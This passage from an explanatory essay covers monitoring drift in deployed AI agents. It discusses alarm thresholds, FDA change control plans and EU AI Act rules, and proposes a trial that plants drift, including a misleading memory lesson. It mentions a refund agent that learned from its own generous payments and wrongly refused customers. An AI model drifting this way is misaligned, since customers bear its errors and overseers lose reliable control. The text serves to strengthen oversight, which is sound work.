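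Reducing the number of alarms also has a downside, often for people other than the reviewers. Nesen and colleagues reworded the instructions for Target's AI judge, partly to reduce alerts to a number staff could review. On their test set, the share of recommendations it flagged fell from 24.1% to 20.3%, but the share of poor recommendations it caught also fell, from 75% to 58%, so shoppers would see more of them.

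The refund shop has the same conflict. A false alarm gives the clerk more work and the manager more complaints, so both have a reason to raise the threshold. A late alarm mostly hurts customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, and they have no say in the threshold. The shop should therefore record the threshold in the baseline and require approval from outside the refund team for any increase, because raising it loosens oversight. It should also log each dismissed alarm and the reason, because real drift may look like a run of false alarms at first.

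Two thresholds avoid some of the conflict. A low one could freeze adjustments for a day while someone investigates, and a higher one could restore human approval. Target's monitor has warning and critical levels, but Nesen and colleagues chose them by judgement and haven't yet measured how quickly these levels detect drift or how often they are wrong.

### Changes that regulators approve in advance

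A medical device company may want to retrain its X-ray-reading software every few months, but a full regulatory review of each new version would take too long. In December 2022, Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

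In its final guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks companies to include three things in a plan. The first is a description of the specific modifications the company intends to make. The second is how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each modification, including the results each must achieve. The third is an assessment of benefits and risks that compares the device with each modification to the unmodified device, and also considers all the modifications together. This last requirement works like a fixed baseline, because it prevents a series of small changes from going unnoticed just because each is close to the one before. A modification that fails its test shouldn't go ahead, and one outside the plan may need a new application.

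A refund plan of this kind might let the limit rise from $20 to $50 after an auditor has confirmed 180 refunds as correct, provided the system still gives the accepted answers on the stored claims. The manager would approve the range and the tests once. A limit of $60 or access to a new database would need her approval again. The approach works best when the company can list its changes beforehand, which is easier for a retrained X-ray system than for an agent that writes its own lessons from every conversation.

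The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

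The Act also covers high-risk systems that learn from their own results. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. The refund agent that learned from its own generous payments had this kind of loop, but the duty probably wouldn't apply to a shop's refund agent.

Both regimes depend heavily on what the company writes down at the start. A useful plan states how far each setting may move and what result would stop the changes, since a vague one, such as "the system will improve its decisions using customer feedback", could cover almost any drift. The company also has to detect unplanned changes, which a plan for deliberate updates doesn't do by itself.

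### Testing the monitors themselves

There is little direct evidence that any of these methods catches harmful drift in working agents. Fernandez simulated the main comparison and ran a small live workflow, but hadn't yet connected the monitor to an agent run by a live language model. *Nautilus Compass* used 100 test prompts, all written by its own researchers. Target's monitor has run for more than six months and led staff to two confirmed defects. That is useful experience, but nobody knows how many defects the monitor missed.

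A convincing trial would introduce drift on purpose. A company could run a copy of its agent on real claims without letting the copy pay anyone. Someone outside the monitoring team would then gradually raise a limit, add a misleading lesson to the copy's memory, and replace the model behind the automated reviewer, without telling the team the dates. The company would set its alarm thresholds before the trial and include periods with no changes to count false alarms.

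The researchers would record how many bad actions the copy proposed before each alarm, how many staff hours the alarms took, and whether restoring the accepted version brought the old behaviour back. They would run a fixed baseline, a rolling comparison and an ordinary quarterly review on the same changes. Thirty changes would give a first estimate. A monitor that caught 24 of them would have a true detection rate between about 63% and 90%. Several companies with different agents would have to take part, because thresholds that work for one model can fail for another.

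The copy wouldn't reproduce how customers and clerks respond to the agent, so companies should also examine drift they discover by accident. For each case, they could publish when the drift began, which alarms went off and who noticed first. If customers' complaints regularly came before the alarms, companies would do better to spend the money on reading complaints.
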